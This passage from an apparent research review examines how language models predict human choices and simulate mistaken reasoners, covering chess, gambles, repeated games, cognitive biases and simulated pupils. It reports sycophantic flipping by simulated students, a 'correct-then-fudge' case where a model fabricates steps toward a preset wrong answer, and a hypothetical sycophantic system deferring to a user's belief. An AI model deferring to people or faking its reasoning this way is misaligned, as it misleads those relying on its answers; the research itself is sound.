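Maia's lead over Leela is 11 points among the weakest players and less than 5 among the strongest, so learning from human games helps most in predicting players whose moves are furthest from correct.

Bad moves are harder to predict than good ones, partly because there are more of them. Maia still predicted moves of almost every quality better than Leela did, including blunders. Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and the Maia model for players rated 1900 gave to the moves people actually played. Maia-2 usually gave those moves a higher probability, and its advantage was clearest on blunders and smaller errors. In 27% of positions, the probability Maia-2 gave to the correct move also rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with only 1% for the separate Maia models.

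McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as making a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network learned to recognise some positions where blunders are more likely. On a test in which half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone, and 71.7% when it also had details such as the players' ratings and remaining time.

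Chess lacks the two defining features of motivated reasoning, which are a wish that the error serves and a need to argue for the conclusion. Both players want to win, so a blunder works against the wishes of the player who makes it, and nobody has to justify a move before making it. A rating also sums up a good deal about a chess player in one number, but no rating records what the coffee drinker hopes is true, which her error depends on. The chess results show only that a system can master a task and still predict people's errors poorly, and that records of what people did can supply much of what it was missing.

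### Gambles

Language models have a large advantage over Leela because they learn from human writing, some of which is about human error. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models from 2024 could predict which of two gambles people would choose. It used 9,831 problems from an existing dataset, each answered by at least 15 people.

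The normative standard here is expected value, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. A certain $5 has an expected value of $5 and a 60% chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so the gamble is the better choice by this standard, but many people would take the $5. Across the dataset, human choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the option of higher expected value, so the standard does predict what people choose, but only roughly.

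When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would behave much more rationally. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value, compared with 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, the smallest model tested. The correlation was generally higher for more capable models.

For three of the four models that Liu and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the correlation with people's real choices but also increased the average squared error. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.48 when it answered directly to 0.61 when it reasoned first. GPT-4-Turbo, from which Liu and colleagues drew many direct answers to each problem, gained less, rising from 0.60 to 0.64. The direct answers were noisy, and GPT-4-Turbo's seemed at times to ignore the probabilities, so even an over-rational forecast was an improvement. But when the models reasoned, they gave the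 same answer every time, which amounts to forecasting that everyone will choose alike. If 60% of people take a gamble, a forecast of 100% gets the majority choice right but is 40 points too high.

Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose. It predicted less rational choices than it had for people, and these were closer to what the human participants had chosen. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but it did not do so when asked about people.

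People also assume that others are more rational than they are. In a second test, the models ranked 47 choices, such as someone taking one sweet over two others, by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with that of human participants, and both were close to the ranking one would infer by assuming that the chooser was rational. Raters checking a developer's system by their own sense of how people behave may therefore approve a forecast that assumes too much rationality, and only a comparison with what people did would expose the error. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to forecast the gambles, so their results do not show whether a human forecaster would have done better than GPT-4o.

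Liu and colleagues suggest that models may get a flattering picture of how people think because they learn from books, news articles and blog posts, which are edited to remove fallacies and mistakes. They did not test this conjecture, which would require comparing models trained on edited and unedited text. It also seems less likely to hold for motivated reasoning than for logical mistakes. An editor will correct a wrong percentage but may well leave alone a column that doubts only the studies whose findings the writer dislikes, because each doubt is reasonable on its own.

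### Base models and assistants in repeated games

The conjecture places the fault in the training text, but it could also lie in post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and post-trained versions from the same developers predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in four families of multi-round games. In one family, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends a message to a buyer, who decides whether to purchase. The seller profits from every sale, so over 20 rounds the buyer learns how far to trust the messages.

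Shapira and colleagues gave each model the game up to the moment of decision and read off the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", rather than asking for a written forecast. They then checked how well these probabilities matched what people did.

Base models predicted human choices better than post-trained models in 213 comparisons and worse in 22. Each comparison is one pair of models on one family of games, so a pair can count up to four times. Shapira and colleagues dropped cases in which the models gave unusable answers or both predicted badly. Base models still won by five to one when both versions received the same plain text, so the format of the prompt does not explain the result. When the prompt explicitly asked what a human would do, base models won 105 to 3 in the two families tested that way.

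The result reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 on games played only once, and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. They also won on the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, for example, they led 61 to 32 in round one but lost 82 to 4 from round two onwards.

Shapira and colleagues explain this by how closely people follow the standard in each case. For a game played once, the standard is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices in these games correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' were. Predicting choices close to the equilibrium improves accuracy when people tend towards it too, but reduces accuracy once players have a history with each other, because they then bluff, bear grudges and punish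 earlier slights.

The mathematics of post-training suggests how this could happen. A common method rewards answers that raters like and penalises the model for moving too far from the base model. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose a base model gives a 60% chance that a player accepts a mean offer and a 40% chance that she rejects it out of spite, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If raters like the gracious answer enough for the exponential term to multiply those odds by 6, the post-trained model puts them at 9 to 1, or 90%. The base model's 60% may have been right. The calculation has the same shape as the one Thaler used for partisans, with the raters' approval in place of the person's wish as the factor that multiplies the odds. Shapira and colleagues did not measure the rewards,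 so this is a plausible account of their result and not a finding.

Liu and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted overly rational choices about gambles, while Shapira and colleagues found that such models predicted lottery choices better than base models did. These findings can both be true, because a post-trained model can expect too much rationality and still beat a base model that understands the problem less well. Liu and colleagues compared models with people and tested no base models, whereas Shapira and colleagues compared two versions of a model. The overly rational predictions also appeared when models reasoned step by step, while Shapira and colleagues read off probabilities without any reasoning. Neither team tested what happens to a base model's lead in long games when both versions can reason first.

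The repeated-game results suggest that a developer who leaves the training text alone and rewards only correct reasoning afterwards may make a model worse at predicting people. The base models had learned something about how people behave, and post-training made that knowledge less available even when the task was to predict people. However, ordinary post-training rewards answers that raters approve of rather than correct reasoning, and it is not designed to score forecasts against what people later do. A developer who scored forecasts this way might avoid the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models, one to meet people's expectations of an assistant and another to match how people behave.

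The study has limits. The human players faced language models, though those in three of the four families did not know this. All 120 pairs were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the strongest commercial systems were not included. The base models' advantage grew with size within the range tested, but Shapira and colleagues leave open whether it continues at the largest scale.

### Newer models and well-known biases

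Researchers noticed early that models were too accurate when simulating ordinary people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (2023), Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had models play many different people answering general-knowledge questions, such as what the melting point of aluminium is. Some of the larger models repeatedly gave the exact answer, whereas real people's guesses would have varied widely. Aher and colleagues called this hyper-accuracy distortion. Simulated students who know too much are a later case of the same problem.

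It is not clear that more recent models are free of it. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), 1,648 people made choices while talking to a chatbot. Three problems tested the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Three others tested status quo bias, a preference for whichever option is presented as the existing one. Before choosing, people had either an easy conversation or one that made them keep track of several linked facts. People showed a clear bias in six of the 12 resulting conditions.

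Pilli and Nallur then asked seven models to choose as each participant would, given the person's demographic details and the conversation so far. With a neutral prompt, GPT-4.1-mini matched whether participants showed a bias in 10 of the 12 conditions, GPT-4.1 in 9, GPT-5-mini in 8 and GPT-5 in only 4. This fits the suspicion that more capable models predict more rational choices, but 12 conditions are few. The order also changed with the prompt. When Pilli and Nallur told the models to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, GPT-5 matched 8 conditions and GPT-4.1 matched 7.

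Even when GPT-4.1 predicted the right bias, it often got the size badly wrong. In one problem, people chose between two college jobs, one of which was sometimes described as the job they already held. After the easy conversation, the effect on people was 0.46 on a standard scale, equivalent to a shift from 39% to 61% choosing an option. For GPT-4.1 it was 2.78, equivalent to a shift from 1% to 99%. A forecaster who correctly predicted the bias but expected everyone to keep their current job would mispredict the choices of a large share of people.

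Predictions of individuals' choices were mixed. On a choice between public transport and a car, GPT-4.1 predicted correctly for 47% of participants without the earlier conversation and 63% with it. To test what caused the improvement, Pilli and Nallur replaced the participants' replies with random text, and accuracy hardly changed. The model seems to have used the form of the conversation rather than anything it learned about the person. To predict a motivated reasoner, it would need to use the person's own words, since those are most likely to reveal what the person wishes were true.

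### Tests closer to motivated reasoning

When Pate and colleagues repeated political experiments with language models, the models' answers did not follow the human pattern. Adding demographic details did not fix this in the one experiment where the researchers tried it. Pate and colleagues conclude that models may not accurately forecast public opinion when motives are involved, but this goes beyond their evidence because they never asked the models for forecasts.

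They cite Yong, Lian and colleagues' *MOTIVEBENCH* (2025) as evidence that models have difficulty identifying motivated reasoning in text, but it tests whether models can infer people's motives and predict their actions. Each test item gives a short profile of a person and a scene, followed by a multiple-choice question about why the person acted as they did or what they would do next. Some scenes come from product reviews, including one by a customer who buys a phone to keep in touch with family. A model can correctly identify why someone bought a phone without being able to detect that the buyer is explaining away the bad reviews.

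The best of the 29 models, GPT-4o, answered 80.9% of the questions correctly. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its score to 76.3% and also made most of the other models less accurate. Yong and colleagues examined some of the errors and found that reasoning led the models towards the most logical explanation, whereas human judges had preferred the one that best fitted the situation. Reasoning did better on the gambles, so it does not always harm prediction. It may do the most harm when people answer by intuition.

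*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses real arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and mark the replies that succeed. Chen and colleagues paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts and asked eight models which ones had worked. When the models played the part of the original poster, they were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, did best.

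Real posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, while the posters simulated by the models were more likely to do so when a reply stayed close to the original post. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of real posters but only 24% of simulated ones, though such replies were rare.

When Chen and colleagues had the models judge the poster's response as outside observers, all eight became more likely to predict that a reply had failed. They now predicted that people would resist arguments that had in fact persuaded them, which is a different error from the one Liu and colleagues found. The new error may reflect reasonable caution, because most replies on such a forum probably change nobody's mind and the models were not told that half of these had. The forum also attracts people who say they are willing to be persuaded.

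None of this measures motive, since a poster who rejects a reply may be protecting a belief or may have found the reply weak. There seem to be no direct tests of whether a model can recognise a motivated argument, perhaps because researchers can rarely know whether a particular piece of writing is motivated. Experiments that assign the motive, as Little and Nunnari's second one did, could avoid this problem. If participants also wrote down their interpretation of the evidence, a model could try to tell from the text who had known their side before reading the evidence, and researchers could check its answers.

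### Filtering bad text out of the training data

The most direct test of the stricter proposal, which removes every example of bad reasoning, would be to train one model with such examples and one without, then compare how well they recognise bad reasoning. Nobody appears to have done this for biased argument. The nearest experiments concern toxic language. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 small language models on differently selected text. Filtering out toxic pages made the models less likely to produce toxic language, but also worse at identifying it. The models that identified it best were trained on text from which the least toxic pages had been removed.

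This supports the worry that a system kept away from something will be poor at spotting it, but the comparison with motivated reasoning is loose. A reader can often identify an insult from the words alone. But the coffee drinker's complaint that a study was too small may be sound, and her bias shows only when she doesn't object to an equally small study with the opposite conclusion. A filter that judged one passage at a time would probably miss that bias. It would therefore remove motivated reasoning from the training data less thoroughly than a toxicity filter removes insults, so it might also do less damage to the model's ability to recognise motivated reasoning. A developer might also accept some loss of that ability if training on false answers harmed the model's own conduct.

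### Whether psychology texts could fill the gap

A defender of training on correct standards can reply that a system doesn't need examples of bad reasoning if it has accurate descriptions, such as those in psychology textbooks.

The models in these experiments were very probably trained on such descriptions, since the research on how people depart from expected value is among the best known in psychology. GPT-4o still predicted that people would follow expected value, so training on a fact does not ensure that a model uses it in a forecast.

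Telling a model that people have biases can also make it predict too much bias. One of Pilli and Nallur's prompts instructed the model to be highly susceptible to biases and named three, including framing and status quo bias. GPT-4.1 correctly showed a bias in all six conditions where people had one, with or without this instruction. In the six conditions where people had none, it showed a bias in three with the neutral prompt and in five with the prompt that named the biases. Knowing that a bias exists did not help it predict when people would not show it. The test is a little unfair as a measure of what a model can learn from textbooks, because the prompt ordered the model to be biased and gave it no figures. An accurate summary of when each effect occurs and how large it is might have worked better.

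The figures matter because "People discount unwelcome evidence" is true of the coffee drinker whether she gives the unfavourable reports nine tenths of their weight and ends at 55%, or gives them one tenth and ends at 88%. The statement rules out 50%, which is an improvement on Bayes' rule alone, but most of the range remains possible.

A textbook that reported the size of the effect would narrow it. Thaler's average results correspond to a factor of about 1.2 in favour of messages people welcome. If the same factor applied to each of the four coffee reports, the odds would be 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 2 to 1, and the forecast would be 67%. That is closer to her 75% than the normative answer is. But Thaler measured how far people trusted messages about politics, so applying the factor to coffee is a guess, and an average can't be used to tell whether this reader is more or less biased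 than most.

The reply is most convincing when the true statements include records of what people did. Liu and colleagues note that simple machine-learning models trained on the gambling dataset captured people's choices well, and that other researchers got similar results by training a language model on it. Maia learned from accurate records of human moves, both good and bad.

A model of motivated reasoning would need records of what each person wished to be true as well as what they concluded, and few records include both. Thaler's first experiment had about 1,000 participants, while each of the nine Maia models was trained on 12 million games.

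## Why a well-informed model struggles to play someone who is mistaken

A model that forecasts the coffee drinker's answer only has to produce a number, but one that simulates her has to keep reasoning as she does while someone argues with her, even if it can work out that the four reports support only even odds. The most detailed tests of this ability come from education, where developers want simulated pupils for new teachers to practise with. These tests concern mistakes in mathematics and science rather than wishful thinking, but the difficulty is similar because the model has to reproduce mistakes it could avoid.

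### What a faithful simulation needs

Suppose a pupil works out 182 − 125 by taking the smaller digit from the larger one in every column. She answers 63, but the correct answer is 57. She has a misconception, a wrong rule that she applies consistently, so producing 63 is only a small part of simulating her. The simulated pupil should make the same mistake in the next subtraction that requires borrowing, and she should get 187 − 125 right, because her rule works there. If a teacher tells her to line up the columns, which she has already done, she should still answer 63. If the teacher explains how to borrow a ten, she should be able to change her mind.

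Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, set out three requirements for simulating a pupil with a misconception. The error should appear wherever the misconception applies. The pupil's mistakes and explanations should follow from what she is supposed to know and believe, and stay stable through a conversation. On everything else she should perform at her own level, neither like an expert nor at random. They also ask developers to state whether teaching can change the pupil's beliefs, and how.

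Yuan and colleagues call the main obstacle the *competence paradox*. Developers train language models to be broadly capable, then ask them to behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. A model can't forget a method at will, so what it has learned may shape its imitation of a novice. That can't be the whole explanation, because a teacher can't forget subtraction at will either and can still pretend to be confused by it. Yuan and colleagues add that nothing in an ordinary language model ties its answers to a fixed account of what the pupil it is imitating knows. Its errors may therefore be superficial changes to expert reasoning. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but other researchers have since tested parts of it.

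### Three kinds of feedback

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether simulated students give up a wrong answer only when given the right correction. They gave seven models a problem and a wrong answer, and told each model to play the student who had given that answer. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback. *Targeted* feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, *misaligned* feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of mathematics, and *generic* feedback said only that the answer was wrong.

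A simulated pupil "flips" when it changes its answer to the correct one. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the proportions of cases in which it flips after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A score of 1 means that the pupil always flips after targeted feedback and never otherwise. A score of 0 means that targeted feedback works no better than the average of the other two. For the model Llama 3.3 70B, on a set of arithmetic problems called Malrule, the score is

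0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73) / 2 = 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10

The other models did no better on these problems with the same basic instructions. The table shows four of the seven.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | +0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | +0.02 |

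Even 0.10 overstates how much Llama 3.3 70B responded to whether the feedback fitted the mistake. It flipped only 0.02 more often after targeted feedback than after misaligned feedback. The other 0.08 came from flipping more often after a detailed hint than after a vague one, whether or not the hint fitted the mistake. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their reasoning hardly helped, and no model scored above 0.14.

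Do and colleagues call this failure sycophantic, but the models rarely just agreed with the teacher. They usually gave a plausible explanation for the new answer, which suggests that they had solved the problem again themselves. One model that received misaligned feedback corrected itself by citing a rule about absolute values that appeared only in the targeted feedback. The models that most often found the right answer after generic feedback tended to have the lowest scores.

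One objection is that nobody told the models which misconception they were supposed to have. Several mistakes can lead to the same wrong answer, so misaligned feedback might reasonably have seemed to address the right one. In a further test, the models first explained how they had reached the wrong answer. Several of the stronger ones described the intended misconception well but still abandoned it when they received feedback. The scores also depend on an assumption about how pupils behave. A real pupil told only to try again may find her own mistake, so a class of real pupils would not necessarily get a perfect score.

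Training improved scores much more than instructions did. Do and colleagues had another model write suitable replies to each kind of feedback, then trained two small models on those replies. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on Malrule and by 0.250 on Eedi, a set of multiple-choice questions that divides misconceptions into finer categories. Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.447 and 0.090. Some of the improvement carried over when a model trained on one set of problems was tested on the other.

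Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers, usually raised the scores further. After targeted feedback, a flip earned 1 point and any other response lost 1. After the other two kinds, a flip lost half a point and any other response earned half a point. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

(2F_T − 1)/3 + (1/2 − F_M)/3 + (1/2 − F_G)/3 = (2/3) × SFS

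A model can therefore earn more only by becoming more selective. Flipping less often across the board would not help it.

### Simulated pupils who know too much

Do and colleagues looked at one exchange at a time, but a teacher may talk to a simulated pupil for much longer. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied conversations between human teachers and simulated children. One child, Raphael, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column and has just answered that 325 − 74 is 351. His profile lists what he has mastered, what he must not understand and some phrases he should use.

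*Competence leakage* occurs when a simulated learner shows knowledge that the person it plays is supposed to lack. Raphael, for example, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so he should get 315 when he takes 30 from 325. But when a teacher asked a simulated Raphael how many of 325 apples would be left if she took 30, he correctly answered 295. Xu and colleagues call this knowledge leakage. They use the term metacognition leakage when the pupil recognises an error that he should not be able to see, as when one simulated Raphael told his teacher that he had probably gone wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit.

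The study covered 3,339 pupil utterances from 130 transcripts. Each transcript was included because human annotators had found at least one violation of the pupil's profile in it, so the data cannot show how often simulated pupils go wrong in general. In the subtraction task, knowledge leakage accounted for 67% of violations and metacognition leakage for 12%. In a science task about identifying a powder, the figures were 55% and 11%. In a simple addition task, they were 37% and 8%, so more than half of the violations there were something other than leakage.

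Xu and colleagues then took earlier cases of leakage and checked whether the same teacher's question would cause another violation. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original errors, broke the profile 62% of the time when it received the subtraction questions on their own. It did so 88% of the time when it also received the earlier conversation turn by turn, and 70% when it generated its own side of that conversation again. In the science task, the corresponding figures were 22%, 37% and 33%.

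Conversation may make leakage more likely because the model has to answer the teacher helpfully while keeping up the misconception. The replayed conversations were also the ones in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, and may have contained earlier slips for it to build on. That would help explain why the leakage rate was lower when the model wrote its own replies. But four of the five model configurations leaked least on isolated questions, so the pattern was not limited to GPT-5.3-chat. A test that asks one question at a time may therefore make a simulator look more faithful than it would be in use.

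### Whether stronger models are better at being wrong

More capable models generally leaked less in Xu and colleagues' tests, but more reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on isolated questions with high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, but worse in conversations.

Another experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a pupil's flawed working with the final answer removed, and told them to continue it without correcting the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models tested, reached the pupil's wrong answer in only 22% of cases and the correct answer in 70%. A far smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, reached the pupil's answer in 70% of cases after training for this task. However, an older language model had generated the pupils' working, so the small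 model may have learned that model's error patterns rather than children's.

The results may differ because the studies gave the models different amounts of detail. Xu and colleagues supplied a detailed profile, which a stronger model may be better at following. Ikram and colleagues supplied the faulty working without describing the rule behind it, and Do and colleagues supplied only the wrong answer. With less detail to follow, a stronger model may be more likely to find the right answer. None of the studies tested this explanation by varying the amount of detail while keeping the task the same.

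Ikram and colleagues also describe a failure that matters for simulating motivated reasoning, which they call "correct-then-fudge". They asked models to write a pupil's reasoning towards a wrong answer fixed in advance. In one problem, Julia buys a packet of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and 12 are left. The packet held 10 spoons, but the pupil had answered 4. Claude Sonnet 4 set up the equation correctly, found 10, and then subtracted 6 for no good reason to arrive at 4.

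A model told that the coffee drinker ends at 75% could fail in the same way. It might weigh the four reports fairly, arrive at 50%, and then add an arbitrary doubt to reach 75%. On Kunda's account, a motivated reasoner would not normally reach 50% first, because her wish shapes her reasoning throughout.

### Making examples of faulty reasoning

Researchers have few records of how pupils arrive at wrong answers, because tests usually keep only the answer. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, developed a method called MISTAKE that generates such reasoning without any human examples of errors. It starts with a mathematics question and its correct answer, and works in four steps:

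1. A language model proposes three wrong answers that a student might give.
2. A second model receives one of these answers and infers a misconception that could explain it.
3. A third model plays a student with that misconception and answers the question.
4. If the simulated student gives the same wrong answer that the process started from, the example gets extra weight in training. If the student gives the correct answer, the method discards the example.

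Suppose a student has to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The correct answer is 27, the largest number minus the smallest. If the proposed wrong answer is 17, the second model may infer that the student thinks the range is the largest number. A student with that belief would answer 17, so the example passes. A vague diagnosis, such as that the student can't calculate a range, would probably lead to a different answer. Ross and Andreas then train the second and third models on the results, use them to generate new examples, and repeat the process.

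Ross and Andreas tested the method on questions for which teachers had written the wrong options and labelled the misconceptions behind them. Given a misconception, Llama 3.1 8B chose the matching wrong option 40.8% of the time before training and 44.4% after. Guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%, so the model remained a poor simulator. Its ability to infer a misconception from an answer improved by about 15% in relative terms. The clearest gain was in inventing wrong answers, where the share that matched one of the teachers' own rose from 23% to 37% when the researchers kept only answers that passed the check.

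GPT-4.1, which received no such training, solved 92.4% of the problems but chose the option matching a given misconception in only 66.3%. The latter was still the highest score among the models tested, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 40.6%. As in Xu and colleagues' study, stronger models did better when given a description of the mistake to follow.

The check in MISTAKE shows that a misconception is consistent with an answer, but not that any child thinks that way. Records of real students can provide that evidence. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator on the records of many students, then adapted it to one student at a time. In chess, the adapted simulators matched the individual player's moves 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was only told whom to imitate. They also reached the recommended move more often after a tutor's advice. But this second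 measure rewards any simulator that follows good advice, and it does not test whether the simulated student would resist bad advice.

### Whether learning mistakes harms a model's own accuracy

A developer who trains a model on faulty reasoning may worry that the model will adopt it. Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* that this can happen in algebra. They began with a model that solved at least 90% of simple equations correctly and trained it to make one kind of error, such as reading 3(x + 2) as 3 + (x + 2). After 800 examples, the model made this error in about 90% of the problems where it applied, but its overall accuracy had fallen to 23%. It had also become worse at problems where the error did not apply.

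Adding just one correct example for every four faulty ones brought the rate of correct solutions back up to 87%, and the model could still reproduce the error. Sonkar and colleagues found some errors much harder to teach than others, and the model barely learned a few of them even after 3,200 examples.

*Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to three small models and compared two uses for them. A "student" model learns a single misconception, while a "tutor" model learns ten and must still solve every kind of problem correctly when asked. The student models lost accuracy, as before, but the tutor models did not. The tutors' accuracy rose from 93% to 98% as the number of examples increased, without any extra correct examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many different errors helps a model tell them apart from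 correct reasoning, but did not test this directly.

The tutor models needed a lot of data, and with 80 examples of each misconception they learned only one of the ten reliably. They also needed examples that included the working. When Liu and colleagues trained models on wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the errors less than 30% of the time at every amount of data tested, and the tutor models' own accuracy fell.

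This suggests that biased conclusions alone would be poor training data for modelling motivated reasoning. A model trained only on the figure of 75% could not learn whether the reader had discounted unwelcome reports. The algebra results also give some reason to train on many people's biases, alongside good reasoning, rather than on one person's alone. However, the experiments tested only whether small models could still solve linear equations, not whether faulty training changed their behaviour more broadly.

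### Where the comparison with motivated reasoning stops

A pupil who subtracts the wrong way round usually has nothing to gain from being wrong, so once she understands borrowing, she has little reason to defend her answer of 63. The coffee drinker has a reason to defend her conclusion and may therefore resist even an accurate correction aimed at her actual mistake. Yuan and colleagues treat motivation and emotion as separate aspects of a student to simulate, alongside what the student knows.

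The Selective Flip Score would be a poor measure of how faithfully a model simulates the coffee drinker. Suppose she changes her mind in 10% of cases, whatever kind of feedback she gets. Her score is 0.10 − (0.10 + 0.10)/2 = 0, the same as for a model that changes its mind in 95% of cases regardless of feedback. The separate flip rates would show the difference, but training a model to raise the score would teach it to accept targeted corrections, which she resists.

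Raphael's profile is closer to her, because it requires him to reject even correct teaching with replies such as "I prefer to do it my way." But the developers added this rule so teachers would practise drawing out his thinking instead of instructing him. The rule does not depend on what he wants to be true, and it makes him equally stubborn about every lesson on borrowing.

The coffee drinker's resistance to a correction depends on whether she welcomes it. She will probably accept at once that an unfavourable report miscounted its participants, but she may ask for proof if someone says the same about a favourable report. A better test would therefore present equally strong corrections, some welcome and some unwelcome, and compare how far the simulated person moved. None of these studies did this.

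Her knowledge may also be less of a problem for the model than Raphael's. He must not know how to borrow, but she can know a great deal about research methods and use it to attack the reports she dislikes. The model can therefore draw on its own expertise when playing her, as long as it applies that expertise unevenly. If a fifth, unfavourable report takes the simulated drinker down to 50% rather than 63%, the model has weighed the report as a fair reader would, not as she would.

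She should not be immovable either. In a faithful simulation, she might resist another lecture on coffee but give some ground when asked how she would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. Asking people that question removed their bias in the death penalty research. It is a kind of targeted correction, although it addresses how she treats the evidence and adds no new facts about coffee.

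## How a system can represent a false belief without holding it

If a model playing the coffee drinker slips back to 50%, it has replaced her view of the evidence with its own. The opposite error is to adopt her view as its own and tell the next person who asks that coffee is 75% likely to be harmless. To avoid both errors, a system has to keep its own beliefs separate from the beliefs it attributes to her. This is logically possible, but whether language models do it reliably is an empirical question.

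### Two probabilities for one claim

The sentence "She believes that coffee is harmless" can be true even if coffee is harmful, and people often make such claims. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, a 2024 study of how people interpret statements about belief, gives the pattern "He thinks that ..., but actually...". A speaker who uses it reports a belief and rejects it without contradiction.

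The same separation applies to probabilities. A system that trusts the four coffee reports assigns a 50% probability to coffee being harmless. It may also forecast a 90% chance that the coffee drinker will say "yes" if a friend asks her whether coffee is harmless. This is higher than her own 75% confidence because people who are fairly confident of something often just say yes. The table shows what happens to all three numbers when a fifth report, unfavourable and as strong as the others, appears. The figures in the last column are illustrative.

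| Situation | Coffee is harmless | Her confidence that it is | She says "yes" when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four reports | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Fifth report appears and she reads it | 25% | 63% | 80% |
| Fifth report appears and she does not read it | 25% | 75% | 90% |

In the last row, the new report changes the system's view of coffee but not its forecast of her answer, because she doesn't know about the report.

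Her answer can still be evidence about coffee. Suppose she has read studies the system has not seen, and would say "yes" 95% of the time if coffee were harmless and 80% if it were not. Her "yes" would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and would raise the system's estimate from 50% to 54%. If she has read only the same four reports, the estimate should stay at 50%. A sycophantic system would move much further towards her view than is justified in either case.

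An answer that reports both quantities might read: "Based on the four reports, there is a 50% chance that coffee is harmless. There is about a 90% chance that she will say it is harmless, because she discounts the reports that found harm." A reader can check the first sentence against the reports and the second against what she says. If the answer were only "75%", it could be an accurate report of her confidence or a wrong estimate of the chance that coffee is harmless.

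*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) uses a small programming language called memo to show what a system needs to represent a false belief without holding it. In its example, a box with a candy label contains a pencil. The observer knows this, but a friend who has seen only the label does not. The program has one variable for what the observer believes is in the box and another for what the observer thinks the friend believes. It models the friend as choosing the guess most likely to be right according to the friend's own belief, so it predicts that the friend will guess "candy".

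A reduced version of the language, memo-junior, has no "thinks" statement, so it cannot represent the friend's false belief. The closest a programmer can get is to write that the friend "knows" what is in the box. This gives the friend the observer's own information, so the program wrongly predicts that the friend will guess "pencil". A forecaster makes the same kind of mistake when it predicts that the coffee drinker will end at 50% because the evidence supports 50%.

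To predict the coffee drinker, the program would need both a second variable and a separate rule for how she updates her beliefs, such as one that halves the weight of unwelcome reports. Unlike the friend, who reasons well from wrong information, she has the right information but weighs it unevenly.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) offers a way to answer the objection that a system storing "coffee is harmless, 75%" believes it in some sense, whatever label the entry carries. The paper argues that a mind can represent something without believing it, and that a belief is correct only if it is true. If someone believes that she is head chef at a French restaurant and she is not, her belief is defective, even if it gives her confidence in the kitchen. By this standard, the system's entry is not a belief about coffee, because its accuracy depends on how confident the coffee drinker is and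 not on whether coffee is harmless. If the coffee drinker were only 60% confident, the entry would be wrong.

A system can represent a woman's false belief about coffee without holding it if it corrects its record of her belief in response to facts about her, and uses a different record when someone asks about coffee. This doesn't require settling whether language models have beliefs at all, which philosophers dispute.

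### Theory and simulation

Philosophers and psychologists call the ordinary ability to work out what other people think and will do *mindreading*. On the *theory* account, people predict others from their knowledge of how minds work. On the *simulation* account, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s, people use their own minds as a model. To predict a friend's decision, someone imagines having the friend's beliefs and wishes, sees what she herself would decide, and expects the friend to decide the same.

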